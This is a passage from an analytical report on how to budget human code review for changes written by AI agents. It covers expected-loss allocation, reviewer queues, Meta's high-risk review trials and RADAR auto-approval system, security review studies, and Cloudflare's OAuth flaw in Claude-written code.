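Dividing the hours in proportion to expected loss does almost as well as the formula, so a team doesn't need to calculate logarithms for each change. Nearly all the gain comes from no longer spending equal time on every change. The size of the gain depends on how much the changes differ in expected loss. If all 500 had the same expected loss, equal time would be the best division.

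Putting changes in the wrong tier raises expected loss more than dividing the hours imprecisely does. If the company puts two of the twenty most dangerous changes in the bottom tier, nobody reads them, so each has an expected loss of $1,000 instead of $58.30. The total rises by about $1,880, or 24%, and spending the 5.7 hours this frees on other changes recovers only about $320. Spending one minute on each change in the bottom tier to check that it belongs there would take 6.7 hours and raise the expected loss elsewhere by about $400. The check would lower the total expected loss even if it found only one of the two misplaced changes.

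The company can also use the formula to decide when to start reviewing a lower tier. With fewer than 46 hours, it should spend all of them on the top twenty changes. It should review the $5 changes only if it has more than about 346 hours.

### How fast people can read

A realistic value for k has to come from evidence about how people read code, and the best-known evidence is twenty years old. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises a study at Cisco in which 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product for ten months. The study covered 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines. Reviewers found far fewer defects per line when a review contained more than 200 lines, and fewer when they read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. The study recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines per review, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes at a time.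 In 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average, according to a passage Conley quotes on his blog.

Smart Bear, which ran the study, sold the reviewing tool that Cisco used. The measure is also limited because it counts only the defects that reviewers found, and the total number is unknown. A large review may contain generated or copied code with few defects to find, and people read simple code faster. By the totals above, the average review had 1,280 lines, over three times the recommended maximum, although a few very large reviews may account for much of that.

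Figures that estimate how many defects a review missed are more useful for the model. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) includes records from five avionics projects. Developers checking their own code read more than 700 lines an hour and found 14% of the defects, while colleagues read a little over 200 lines an hour and found 68%. At the colleagues' pace, an hour on a 200-line change gives k ≈ 1.1, close to the example's value of 1. The difference can't be due to speed alone, since developers tend to overlook their own mistakes. If the curve from developers' reviews of their own code also applied to colleagues, colleagues reading 200 lines an hour would have found only about 41% of the defects.

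People often read faster than the recommended rate. In *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013), inspectors read about 630 lines an hour, including blank lines and comments. They used checklists that focused on particular parts of the code, so they probably read some of it slowly and skimmed the rest.

Security defects seem harder to catch when a change is spread across more of the system. Paul and colleagues' 2021 study of the Chromium OS project, summarised in *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024), compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Reviews were more likely to catch a defect if they were longer and less likely if they covered more directories.

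In the model, a longer change has a lower k because an hour of review covers a smaller share of it. Suppose an 800-line change has an expected loss of $1,000 and a k of 0.25 instead of 1. With λ still at $58.30, the formula gives it 5.8 hours of review, about twice as many as with a k of 1. The expected loss remaining after review is $233, four times as much.

AI-written code may lower k even when it is no longer than human-written code. Agents can leave a change with no explanation of its purpose, and developers in a study by Agarwal and colleagues complained that they had to work out that purpose before they could judge the code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those asked about poorly explained changes, 42% said they now spent extra time understanding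 them more often, and 25% said less often.

### Where the model goes wrong

Reviewers cannot find some faults however long they read, because the cause lies in another team's code or in data that does not exist yet. The exponential curve does not account for these faults, since it implies that a reviewer with enough time would find any fault. Suppose half the faults in the top twenty changes are of this kind. The best division then gives those changes slightly less time, about 2 hours 17 minutes each, but the remaining expected loss more than doubles, from $7,830 to about $17,080. More reading cannot reduce most of that loss, so the company should put its effort into boundaries and staged releases.

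The curve also implies that the first minutes are the most productive. But in unfamiliar code, a reviewer may need half an hour to understand the surrounding code before finding anything, and then the 32 minutes for each $100 change would be mostly wasted. Reading half of those changes for an hour each would be better. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) solves the allocation problem for detection curves of any shape, but a team seldom knows the shape of its own curve. A minimum reading time for each tier is a reasonable substitute.

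Reviewers also get tired. If their concentration fades after 60 to 90 minutes, nobody should spend 2 hours and 51 minutes reading a login change in one sitting. The team can split the time between two days or two people. Fatigue also carries over to later reviews. Newman and colleagues found that 56% of respondents felt more mentally drained by review than before AI-assisted coding, while 24% disagreed.

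Average losses can hide catastrophic risks. A change with a one-in-ten chance of a $10,000 loss and one with a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 billion loss both have an expected loss of $1,000, but only the second could destroy the company. Past incidents are little help in estimating such a loss, because it has usually never happened. The tier table already ranks such changes by impact, and the company should also give them a minimum reading time, however few hours the formula assigns.

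Errors in the estimates have a fairly small effect on the formula's result for changes that people do read. Doubling pL adds only 42 minutes when k is 1 per hour. An estimate that wrongly falls below λ is much more harmful because then no one reads the change. This is another reason to let a risk score raise a tier but never lower it.

### Queues for the few people who can review

The budget model uses every available reviewer hour, as if all the changes were waiting at the start of the week and it didn't matter when they merged. Real changes arrive irregularly, and if reviewers have no spare time, the queue of waiting changes grows without limit.

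Technion's *Non-Parametric Models of a Service System* gives a standard approximation for a queue with one reviewer:

average wait ≈ average review time × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (C²ₐ + C²ₛ) ÷ 2

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's time in use. Cₐ measures how irregularly changes arrive, and Cₛ measures how much review times vary. Each is a standard deviation divided by the corresponding mean. A common starting assumption is that both are 1, which makes the last factor 1 as well.

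Suppose the bookkeeping service has one security engineer who sets aside ten hours a week for review, and each change takes an average of 2.5 hours to review.

| Share of review hours in use | Average wait, in reviews | Average wait, in weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 4 | 1 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.25 |
| 95% | 19 | 4.75 |

Raising a reviewer's utilization from 80% to 95% adds less than one change a week but nearly four weeks of waiting. Agents can make this worse by delivering changes in bursts, for example after working overnight. If C²ₐ rises from 1 to 4, every wait in the table becomes two and a half times as long. Adding a second qualified engineer to the same queue cuts the average wait from nine reviews to about 4.3, even if extra work keeps both engineers at 90% utilization, because each change can go to whoever is free first.

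A team's average load can hide an overloaded reviewer. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) reports that review work in open-source projects falls heavily on a few people, but it does not establish whether the same is true at companies. A company whose developers use half of their review hours on average could still have one payments expert using 95%.

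Long waits put pressure on reviewers to approve. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company that set out to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier number while the pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier size, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. Each reviewer would have needed roughly three and a half times the hours to keep reading at the same pace.

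They did not find those hours. The share of pull requests that received a human review with at least one written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer's approvals without a comment roughly doubled. For changes with a commented review, the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose from about 63 hours to a peak near 114, then settled around 73. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting work bypass commented human review. Reviewers can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, and the share of reverts did not rise, but counting reverts would reveal little about rare, serious faults.

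Reviewers elsewhere describe the same pressure. Of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed, 41% felt pushed to review faster at least half the time, and 35% said that at least half the time their reviews were less thorough than they wanted. One interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". In the budget model, halving the review time on a $1,000 change, from 2 hours 51 minutes to about 1 hour 25, raises the remaining expected loss from $58 to $241.

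### Fitting the top tier to the experts

A team can work out how many changes its top tier can hold before the queue forms:

top-tier changes per week = qualified hours × target load ÷ person-hours per change

Suppose four people at the bookkeeping service are qualified to review tier 4, and each can give it eight hours a week. At a target load of 80%, they have 25.6 hours available. If two people spend an hour and a half each on every change, a change takes three person-hours, so they can review eight a week. "Qualified hours" should exclude time from anyone who would approve a change without being able to judge it, however senior they are.

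Suppose the tier table sends fourteen changes a week to tier 4. Reviewing them takes 42 hours, but even with no slack the four reviewers have only 32, so the backlog grows by more than three changes a week. Moving six of the changes to tier 3 would shorten the queue, but those six would be just as dangerous, and the team would be knowingly misclassifying them.

Splitting large changes is often the quickest effective remedy, but it works only if it separates the dangerous part from the rest. In the model, cutting the 800-line change into four equal parts with $250 of expected loss each saves nothing, because the parts still need 5.8 hours in total and leave the same $233 of expected loss. If one 200-line part carries $970 of the risk and the other three carry $10 each, reviewers can spend 2.8 hours on the dangerous part and none on the others, which leaves only $88. Equal parts may still help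 tired reviewers, though the reviewer of each part should be able to see the others. If five of the fourteen changes contain a small sensitive part that needs only one person-hour, splitting them saves ten hours.

Boundaries take longer to build but keep saving time afterwards. If three of the fourteen changes are to report pages that still hold the database password, moving those pages behind the expenses service puts later changes to them in tier 2 and saves another nine hours a week. The load rises during the move, but then this saving and the splitting together bring it down to 23 hours, within the 25.6 available.

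Until then, the company has to slow down generation. It can limit agents to eight new tier 4 changes a week and give them lower-tier work the rest of the time. In the 500-change example, one more dangerous $1,000 change leaves roughly $58 of expected loss after its own review, and taking 2.8 hours of review from other changes adds about $166. The change should therefore be worth at least $224 or so to the business, on top of the cost of writing it.

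Newman and colleagues asked developers which measures other than AI tools had helped most. About 18% had used or seen a block on very large or complex changes, and 11% of all respondents named it among their two most helpful measures, or about three in five of those who had used or seen it. Assigning more people or hours was more common, at 31%, but it was also named by 11% of all respondents, only about a third of those who had used or seen it. The most popular measure was to have developers review their own changes before submitting them. These are opinions, and respondents who had seen few measures had few to choose from, but they suggest that extra hours alone are a weak remedy. AI review did not obviously relieve the pressure either, since developers who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, perhaps because those with the longest queues were most likely to try it.

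## Reviewing the high-risk changes

The budget for reviewer hours was based on the assumption that a reviewer finds 63% of the serious faults in a change in an hour of close reading. A tiered scheme depends heavily on that assumption, because the hours saved on harmless changes are wasted if reviewers spend them on a dangerous change and still miss what is wrong with it.

Hardly anyone has tested this on real changes. The closest evidence is a pair of randomised trials at Meta, which measured reviewers' behaviour but not the problems they prevented. Other researchers have planted faults in small pieces of code and counted how many reviewers found them.

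### Meta's trial of an extra reviewer

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, July 2026) reports both trials. The first ran for five weeks on 15,794 code changes in the riskiest 5% by Meta's risk score. Of these, 7,981 were randomly assigned to ordinary review and 7,813 to a new workflow.

In the new workflow, a recommendation system added a reviewer who had recently worked on the same files or with the same author. The author saw a warning if they tried to merge while the score was still high and neither that reviewer nor another highly recommended one had approved. They could bypass the warning by giving a reason, such as an urgent fix.

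| Measure | Difference from ordinary review |
|---|---|
| Changes that authors abandoned | +13.09% |
| Merged changes whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Long comments | +9% |
| All comments | +6.18% |
| People who commented | +5.63% |
| Versions of each change | +4.89% |
| Reviewers' years at the company | +2.21% |
| Time reviewers spent actively reviewing | +0.97% |
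| Time from submission to merge | +0.45% |
| Rejections | no significant difference |

The 9.56% is a relative increase, and Paraspatki and colleagues give no base rate. If 20% of the risky changes had ended below the threshold under ordinary review, about 22% would have done so in the new workflow, and the other 78% would still have merged with a high score.

The 0.45% covers the whole period from submission to merge, including waiting, testing and rewriting, although the paper's summary describes it as reviewing time. Active reviewing time rose by 0.97%, or about 12 seconds on a 20-minute review. The workflow added a person to each change but very little reading, so the trial can't show what an extra hour of close reading would achieve. The workflow acted as a nudge that made authors and reviewers somewhat more careful and took almost no extra time.

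A lower score is also weak evidence that a change became safer. The author may have fixed a fault that a reviewer found, but authors could also clear the warning by adding a plan for a safe rollback, such as putting the new code behind a feature flag, which may leave the fault in place. A flag doesn't help with a data leak that nobody notices. Paraspatki and colleagues also mention that authors often reworked a change until it fell below the threshold and no longer needed the extra reviewer. This gives authors a reason to lower the score whether or not the code improves.

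The rise in abandoned changes is just as hard to interpret. Some authors probably realised that their change was a bad idea. Others may have split theirs into pieces that each scored lower and submitted those instead. The paper doesn't track what happened to the abandoned work. It also reports a "low bypass rate" for the warning without giving a figure, so nobody outside Meta can tell how often authors merged a risky change without the approval.

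The researchers acknowledge that the trial also did not measure incidents. It was too small to do so. In Meta's 2023 backtest, about 0.9% of the riskiest 5% of changes caused incidents. At that rate, each half of the trial would have had around 70 incidents, and chance alone could make the halves differ by about 20. Meta would have needed roughly 340,000 risky changes, or about two years at the trial's pace, to reliably detect a 10% reduction in incidents.

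### Choosing the reviewer

Engineers complained that the added reviewer was often the wrong person. The recommendation system had learned from past reviews to predict who would respond to a change, and the person most likely to respond may know little about the code. Paraspatki and colleagues trained a new system to favour people with recent, substantial involvement. The scores it learned from gave 55% of the weight to a candidate's history with the change's author, 40% to experience with the relevant files and comments on changes to them, and 5% to how recent that activity was.

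The second trial compared the two systems for two weeks on 5,372 changes in the riskiest 2.5%. Reviewers picked by the new system wrote 9.94% more comments and accepted 7.77% more changes. Total active reviewing time also rose by 10.79%, which suggests that the extra acceptances were not just careless approvals. This rise was about eleven times the increase from adding a reviewer in the first trial, but it only just reached statistical significance, and the two trials covered different sets of changes. Final risk scores, abandonments and time to merge did not change significantly.

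Some independent evidence suggests that a reviewer's history with the author matters, as well as their knowledge of the code. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) examined reviews of Chromium OS, the open-source operating system behind Google's Chromebooks. Reviews were more likely to catch a security flaw if the author and reviewer had often reviewed each other's work, and if the reviewer had often reviewed the same file before.

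A reviewer's total number of past reviews had the opposite association. This doesn't show that experience makes people worse at reviewing, because the busiest reviewers may receive the hardest changes or have the least time for each. But it suggests that general experience is a poor qualification for reviewing a particular change. This is a reason to doubt rules that require only a senior engineer's approval, like the one press reports attributed to Amazon.

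If an agent wrote the change, a reviewer's history with the developer who submitted it is less useful, so the reviewer's knowledge of the files should probably count for more than it does in Meta's weights.

### What reviewers miss when they read for security

Even well-chosen reviewers overlook many security flaws. In 2013, Anne Edmundson and colleagues paid 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably better at finding them.

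In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether it helps to tell reviewers what to look for. They gave 150 participants, most of them professional developers, a 160-line change that let users register for a web service. The change contained two flaws. If a database command failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

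Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. The first received no special instructions, and the second was asked to focus on security. The third and fourth were also asked to focus on security and were given a security checklist. The third group's checklist had 22 items, while the fourth's had only the seven that applied to this change.

| Group | Participants | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
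|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Asked to look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Asked, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Asked, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Participants who received no instructions found 12% of the flaws, while the other three groups found 54%, a very large effect for a sentence of instructions. Braz and colleagues summarise this as an eightfold increase, which refers to the odds (the number of times reviewers found a flaw divided by the number of times they missed it).

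The comments help explain the result. Several people in the first group said they had concentrated on structure or readability, and one assumed that there would be "some separate security assessment". The only one who noticed the password in the log worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake. Most people who missed MD5 after being told to look for security problems said they lacked the knowledge, which such an instruction doesn't provide.

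Braz and colleagues detected no added benefit from the checklists, but with about 40 people in a group, the experiment could have missed a moderate one. For MD5, the results are compatible with the short checklist lowering the detection rate by as much as 13 percentage points or raising it by as much as 28.

The effect of the instruction may also be smaller at work. Participants in an experiment who are told to look for security problems will expect to find one. A reviewer who gets the same request for every login change, and finds nothing in the first fifty, may stop paying attention to it. Still, the instruction takes almost no effort to add, and a reviewer who sees only a "high risk" label has to guess what the danger is.

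Paul and colleagues show which security flaws are hardest for reviewers to see. They searched 404,878 Chromium OS reviews for flaws that reviewers had caught, and traced others from the project's bug tracker back to the reviews where reviewers had missed them. The table lists some of the types they found.

| Type of flaw | Caught in review | Missed in review |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
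| Failure to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Faulty coordination between tasks running at once | 109 | 13 |
| Wrong calculation, such as the size of a buffer | 65 | 17 |
| Missing or weak checks on input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |
| Failure to verify that data is authentic | 0 | 13 |

These numbers are not detection rates, because Paul and colleagues collected the two groups separately. They also found the caught flaws by searching reviewers' comments for security terms such as "race" and "overflow", which may have favoured types of flaw with well-known names. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large for the search method alone to explain.

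Flaws that reviewers usually caught tend to be visible in a few lines. Anyone who knows a dangerous function, for example, will recognise a call to it. To see that a permission check is missing, the reviewer has to know that there should be one, and then look through other files in case it is there. The faults that matter most in tier 4, which contains login, permissions and payments, are often the kind that reviewers are worst at finding.

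### Where attention goes within one change

Code review tools usually list changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files shown earlier received more comments, even after allowing for how much of each file had changed.

They then gave 106 developers a change with five short files, with one fault in the first file and another in the last. For half the participants, they swapped the two. One fault left customers at membership level 2 without a discount that, according to the comment above the code, they should have received. The other was a missing `break` statement, which made the program charge British customers the wrong shipping cost.

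Participants had 64% lower odds of finding the discount fault when its file came last than when it came first. If 60% of reviewers would find it in the first file, about 35% would find it in the last. The position of the missing `break` made no difference. Fregnan and colleagues tested only one fault of each kind, so the reason is uncertain. It may be that reviewers can spot a missing `break` while skimming because it is a familiar mistake, but have to compare the code with its description to find the discount fault.

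*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), a much larger study, found a far weaker effect on what happened after the merge. It covered 330,343 multi-file pull requests and examined files that developers edited again in the next pull request. For files listed first, 56.7% of these later edits were part of a bug fix, compared with 61.5% for files listed thirtieth. The correlation between position and later bug fixes was only about 0.02. The measure is crude, since an edit in a bug fix doesn't prove that the earlier change caused the bug, but the results suggest that a better file order alone would not prevent many faults.

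The number of files had a clearer effect on attention. Each additional file lowered a given file's odds of receiving any comment by 8.7%, so a file in a ten-file change had about half the odds of one in a two-file change. Files that later needed a bug fix were slightly more likely to have received comments. Reviewers may have recognised difficult code but missed the fault in it, or commented only on its style. A comment is therefore a doubtful sign that a review worked, and the same applies to the higher comment counts in Meta's trials.

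For a change in the highest risk tier, the author can put a link to the sensitive file at the top of the description, and two reviewers can read the files in opposite orders. Both take little extra effort, although nobody seems to have tested the use of opposite orders.

Comments from AI reviewers also affect where human reviewers look. Rosalia Tufano and colleagues reported in 2024 on an experiment in which 29 experts reviewed programs with or without an automatic review to start from. Those who had one concentrated on the places it flagged and looked less elsewhere. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

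This is a particular concern for tools that highlight risky lines. Meta's tool missed the lines responsible for an outage nearly half the time, and in those cases reviewers who concentrated on the highlighted blocks would be looking at the wrong code. A reviewer can avoid this by reading the change first and the automated comments afterwards, as a second opinion.

### How reviewers approach AI-written changes

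Reviewers say they apply a stricter standard to code from an AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports answers to questions about trust and evidence, from what appears to be the same survey of 239 practitioners that asked which types of change people would accept without more explanation. The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose each answer.

| Answer | Human-written change | AI-written change |
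|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7 | 15.5 |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are usually what justify approval | 41.0 | 23.8 |
| Own reasoning through the critical cases is usually what justifies it | 28.5 | 55.2 |
| Would block approval if part of the change remained uncertain | 19.4 | 43.9 |
| Would approve and note the uncertainty | 19.8 | 5.5 |
| Would stop reviewing if it was unclear who owned the change | 14.6 | 29.3 |

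Respondents reported using an average of 2.9 kinds of checks on AI-written code, compared with 3.0 on human-written code. For AI-written code, they relied less on the author's reasoning and more on running tests, and a fifth sometimes rewrote part of the logic to see whether it was right. Of the 158 who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, the most common reason.

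Developers may not review code the way they say they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Singh and colleagues labelled proposed code revisions as human-written or AI-written and asked 385 developers whether to accept them. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. An earlier laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, with 28 students, found that telling people a language model had written the code changed how they inspected it. The evidence is therefore mixed, but it gives reviewers more reason to insist on simpler code than to rely on their distrust of AI. Reviewers can ask for a simpler version before they start reading, and an agent can often produce one in minutes.

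When respondents ranked review activities by time spent, working out the intent of a change from its description ranked lower for AI-written changes than for human-written ones, while running the code ranked higher. Giving intent a lower priority may be a mistake in the top tier. Even if it makes sense to distrust a description that an agent wrote, a reviewer who doesn't know what the code is supposed to do cannot notice that part of it is missing. Running the code reveals a missing permission check only if somebody tries a request that the program should refuse.

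### The missing check in Cloudflare's OAuth library

In 2025, Cloudflare published a software library that Anthropic's model Claude had largely written. The library, workers-oauth-provider, lets a service handle OAuth, the standard by which people give one application access to their account on another without sharing the password. Suppose a customer of the online bookkeeping service wants to connect a tax app:

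1. The tax app sends the customer's browser to the bookkeeping service, along with a return address.
2. The customer agrees, and the service sends the browser to the return address with a one-time code.
3. The tax app exchanges the code for a token, a digital key to the customer's data.

The code is valuable to anyone who receives it, so before step 2 the service has to check that the tax app registered the return address in advance. Otherwise, an attacker can send the customer a link that names the tax app but gives the attacker's own return address, and the service will send the code there.

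According to the library's README, Cloudflare's engineers reviewed Claude's output thoroughly, and security experts familiar with the OAuth standards checked every line against them. Yet the library shipped without the check in step 2. According to the advisory for the flaw, CVE-2025-4143, the library compared the address with the registered list only in step 3, after the authorization code had gone out. An attack would work only on someone who had already approved the application, and only if the service approved repeat requests automatically, as many do.

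The advisory acknowledges this is a basic and well-known mistake. It adds that the library's author knew the requirement and had thought about it a great deal while designing the library, but forgot to make sure the check was in the code.

The case is informative because the usual explanations for a missed fault don't apply. Cloudflare's reviewers were experts, knew that the code was sensitive and AI-written, and were looking for security problems. But a single case can't show that AI-written code is more dangerous or that expert review is useless. Human programmers have made the same mistake many times, and nobody has counted the faults the reviewers removed.

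The flaw was a missing input check, a type that Chromium OS reviewers missed 72 times and caught nine times. Comparing every line with the standard may even have made it harder to find, because a reviewer who looks up the rule for each line will never reach a rule that no line implements. Starting from the rules and looking for the code that implements each one gives a much better chance of finding the flaw, although in this case a quick search would have found the check in step 3 and might have stopped there. The author had also thought about the requirement at length and may have remembered it as already handled. A test that sent an unregistered address in step 1 and expected a refusal would have exposed the flaw.

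### A procedure for close review

The evidence suggests a way to review a tier 4 change, though nobody has tested the whole procedure. Suppose an agent at the bookkeeping service writes a 300-line change that lets accountants download their clients' expenses. Most of it affects the page and the file format, but part of it alters the expenses service, which controls who can see which customer's data.

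The code owner first states the threat in a sentence describing a specific failure, for example, "An accountant downloads the expenses of a client who has dismissed them." This gives the reviewer the kind of direction that made a large difference in Braz and colleagues' experiment, and is more specific than a request to consider security. One or two threats are enough for most changes. If there is a second reviewer, the owner can give them a different threat, such as the export producing wrong totals.

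Before reading the code, the reviewer lists what it must do to prevent that failure. The service must identify the accountant from the login session. At the moment of the download, not just when the page loads, it must confirm that the client still employs them, and refuse if it cannot. The finished file must not stay at an address that anyone can open later. The reviewer then finds the line that meets each requirement and confirms that it runs on every route to the data, starting with the expenses service, wherever it appears in the list of files. The reviewer checks deleted lines just as carefully.

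This list is meant to reveal what is missing from the screen, whereas the checklists in the experiment helped people notice something already there. Those checklists added little, and many people either recognised MD5 without help or did not know that it was weak. A list of requirements may still fail if the reviewer doesn't know the system well enough to write it, which is a good reason to give the job to someone who has reviewed those files before. For a standard such as OAuth, the published requirements can supply most of the list.

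Next, the reviewer asks for evidence. Passing tests are not enough if the same agent wrote the tests and the code. The most useful test is one in which a dismissed accountant requests the file and the service refuses. The reviewer can verify this test by deleting the permission check in a scratch copy and running the test again. If the test still passes, it isn't testing the permission check. The reviewer should also try at least one forbidden request. If the plan for undoing the change depends on the feature flag, the reviewer should turn the flag off in a test system.

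At 200 lines an hour, reading the change takes an hour and a half. The list and the tests might take another hour. The total would then be two and a half hours, close to the 2 hours and 51 minutes that the budget allowed for each of the most dangerous changes. The work splits naturally into two sessions, one for reading and one for testing.

Finally, the reviewer records the decision in the change. The record needs only a few lines, covering the threat, the place in the code that meets each requirement, the tests the reviewer ran, anything they couldn't verify, and who is accountable for the code. To write "permission check: line 84 of the expenses service", the reviewer has to find the check, so that step would be harder to skip than if they only had to tick a box.

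The team should decide in advance what to do when a reviewer is still unsure about a change. If the possible harm is visible and reversible, such as a badly formatted file, the reviewer can approve the change with a note and release it gradually behind a flag. If the uncertainty is about who can read the data, the change should wait. Urgent repairs will sometimes have to go out before the review is finished, so the team needs a bypass like Meta's, with a written reason. The team should count how often the bypass is used and have the owner finish reviewing each of these changes the next working day.

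## Approving the low-risk changes with little or no human review

A team can spend two and a half hours on one login change only if most other changes take its reviewers almost no time. Something besides a human reader has to catch the faults in those other changes or limit the harm they do. Meta has published the most detailed account of how to do this. Its system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), determines whether a change can merge without a human reviewer.

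### One agent-written change in RADAR

Suppose RACER, Meta's agent for routine maintenance, submits a change that deletes an unused function. RADAR first checks where the change came from. The runbook that RACER followed must have a clean record over the past 60 days and be within its daily quota. Meta sets the quota at between 10 and 2,000 changes per runbook so that a faulty one cannot flood the codebase.

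The change must then pass a set of fixed rules. The automated tests must be in an acceptable state, and no reviewer may have already rejected the change. It must not touch open-source code, code under Sarbanes-Oxley controls, code that requires an additional review, or anything on a list of blocked files and phrases. A change that breaks any of these rules goes to a person.

RADAR then checks the change's risk score against a limit set by each organisation. In some of Meta's organisations, a change from a runbook on an approved list qualifies if it is among the safest 50% of changes, while changes from other runbooks and AI bots must be among the safest 20%. One organisation has relaxed its limit for bots so far that it effectively relies on the next step alone for their changes.

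In that step, a language model reads the change and looks for signs of safety or risk. Signs of safety include deleting dead code, restructuring, adding log messages and updating tests. If the change alters what the program does, the model must assess whether the change is correct and low-risk enough to skip human review. The change goes to a person if the model finds any sign of risk or if its confidence in any part of the change is below 8 out of 10.

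A confidence of 8 is the model's rating of its own judgement, not an 80% chance that the change is safe. Abreu and colleagues avoided such ratings for the risk score because they expected them to be inconsistent. The safe categories also need some care, because changes to logging can introduce security flaws. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, one of the two planted flaws was a log message containing a password, and the OpenSSH flaw of 2024 came from an edit to logging code.

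If the change passes every step, RADAR approves it and waits for a set time before merging it. A human reviewer can still reject the change during the delay, but this is a safeguard only if someone checks it.

### The path for human-written changes

When a person wrote the change, RADAR makes two decisions. The first, called verification, is whether the change can merge before a human reviews it. The author must have an eligible job or have made more than ten changes in the past year, and must also belong to a team with an on-call rotation, so that someone can respond if the change fails. Interns must have been at the company for at least 60 days. The change then goes through the fixed rules, the language model and the risk score. By default, only the safest 5% of changes qualify.

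RADAR automatically tests a verified change against stricter criteria. If the change passes, RADAR waives the deferred review and no other person has to read the change. Authors can always choose to wait for a human reviewer.

A runbook's change can qualify if it is in the safest half, while an engineer's change has to be in the safest twentieth, because a runbook does one narrow task and has a record at that task, whereas an engineer may submit anything. The order of the two decisions is also useful to copy. A company can start with deferred review, see what the reviewers find, and then waive review only for the kinds of change in which they find nothing.

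### What Meta's results can show

Meta reports that RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%, with a peak of 25,000 reviews in a day. It also reports that reverts were one third as common among RADAR-reviewed changes as among other changes, and production incidents were one fiftieth as common.

The second figure sounds like proof that these changes did not need human review. But RADAR picked them because they looked safe, and changes that look safe cause fewer incidents whether or not anyone reads them. The 2023 data from Abreu and colleagues gives an idea of how large that effect is. Meta's ordinary process at the time included peer review for safe and risky changes alike. The half with the highest scores still caused 84.6% of the incidents under the regression and 88.5% under the best language model. The gap between the two halves was therefore

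84.6 ÷ 15.4 ≈ 5.5 for the regression, and 88.5 ÷ 11.5 ≈ 7.7 for the language model.

Sorting changes by risk score alone made the safer half look five to eight times safer. RADAR also excludes sensitive code, runbooks with a recent incident, and changes that a language model flags as risky. If the score accounts for a sixfold gap and the other filters together account for an eightfold one, selection alone would produce a 48-fold gap, and skipping review made almost no difference. If selection alone would have produced a 100-fold gap, skipping review doubled the incidents. The reported gap is consistent with both cases, so it doesn't show whether skipping review caused more incidents.

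The difference between the two results also suggests selection. Meta trained the score on incidents and requires runbooks to have had no incidents, so its filters probably remove incidents more thoroughly than reverts, many of which have harmless causes.

It isn't clear which changes the rates describe, either. Meta gives them "out of RADAR reviewed diffs", a group that includes 203,570 changes RADAR did not merge. Some of these presumably merged after a person read them, so the rates would partly reflect human review. Others may never have merged and so couldn't have caused an incident. If none of them merged, the incident rate among changes that reached production was about one thirty-first of the rate elsewhere, and the revert rate was more than half the rate elsewhere.

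Meta does not report the number of incidents. One fiftieth of the 2023 rate (305 incidents in 181,052 changes) would mean between 11 and 18 incidents, depending on which total number of changes is correct. With so few incidents, the true ratio could easily be 1 in 30 or 1 in 90, and one very bad incident could do more harm than all the others combined.

According to a footnote, experts examined all the incidents and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This may mean that a reviewer would not have caught any of them, which would be the paper's best evidence that skipping review was harmless. Read literally, it means only that no reviewer did catch them, which is to be expected if nobody reviewed the changes. Even on the first reading, the evidence is the judgement of people who already knew what had gone wrong, and Meta doesn't explain how they reached it.

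Meta also tested a looser threshold, under which changes in the safest 50% could qualify instead of only those in the safest 25%. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes, but Meta gives no earlier approval rate, so the size of the gain is unknown. The evidence that safety held up is even weaker, because Meta repeats the same figures of one third and one fiftieth, calculated across all 535,290 changes, including those from before the threshold moved. Incidents could have risen after the move without the rise being visible in that average.

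Meta reports that RADAR reduced the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. If the researchers meant that other changes took 330% longer, RADAR's changes took about 77% less time. If they meant 3.3 times as long, RADAR's took about 70% less. The reported 35% cut in the median time spent waiting for and undergoing review is possible, but easy changes would probably have gone through faster under human review too.

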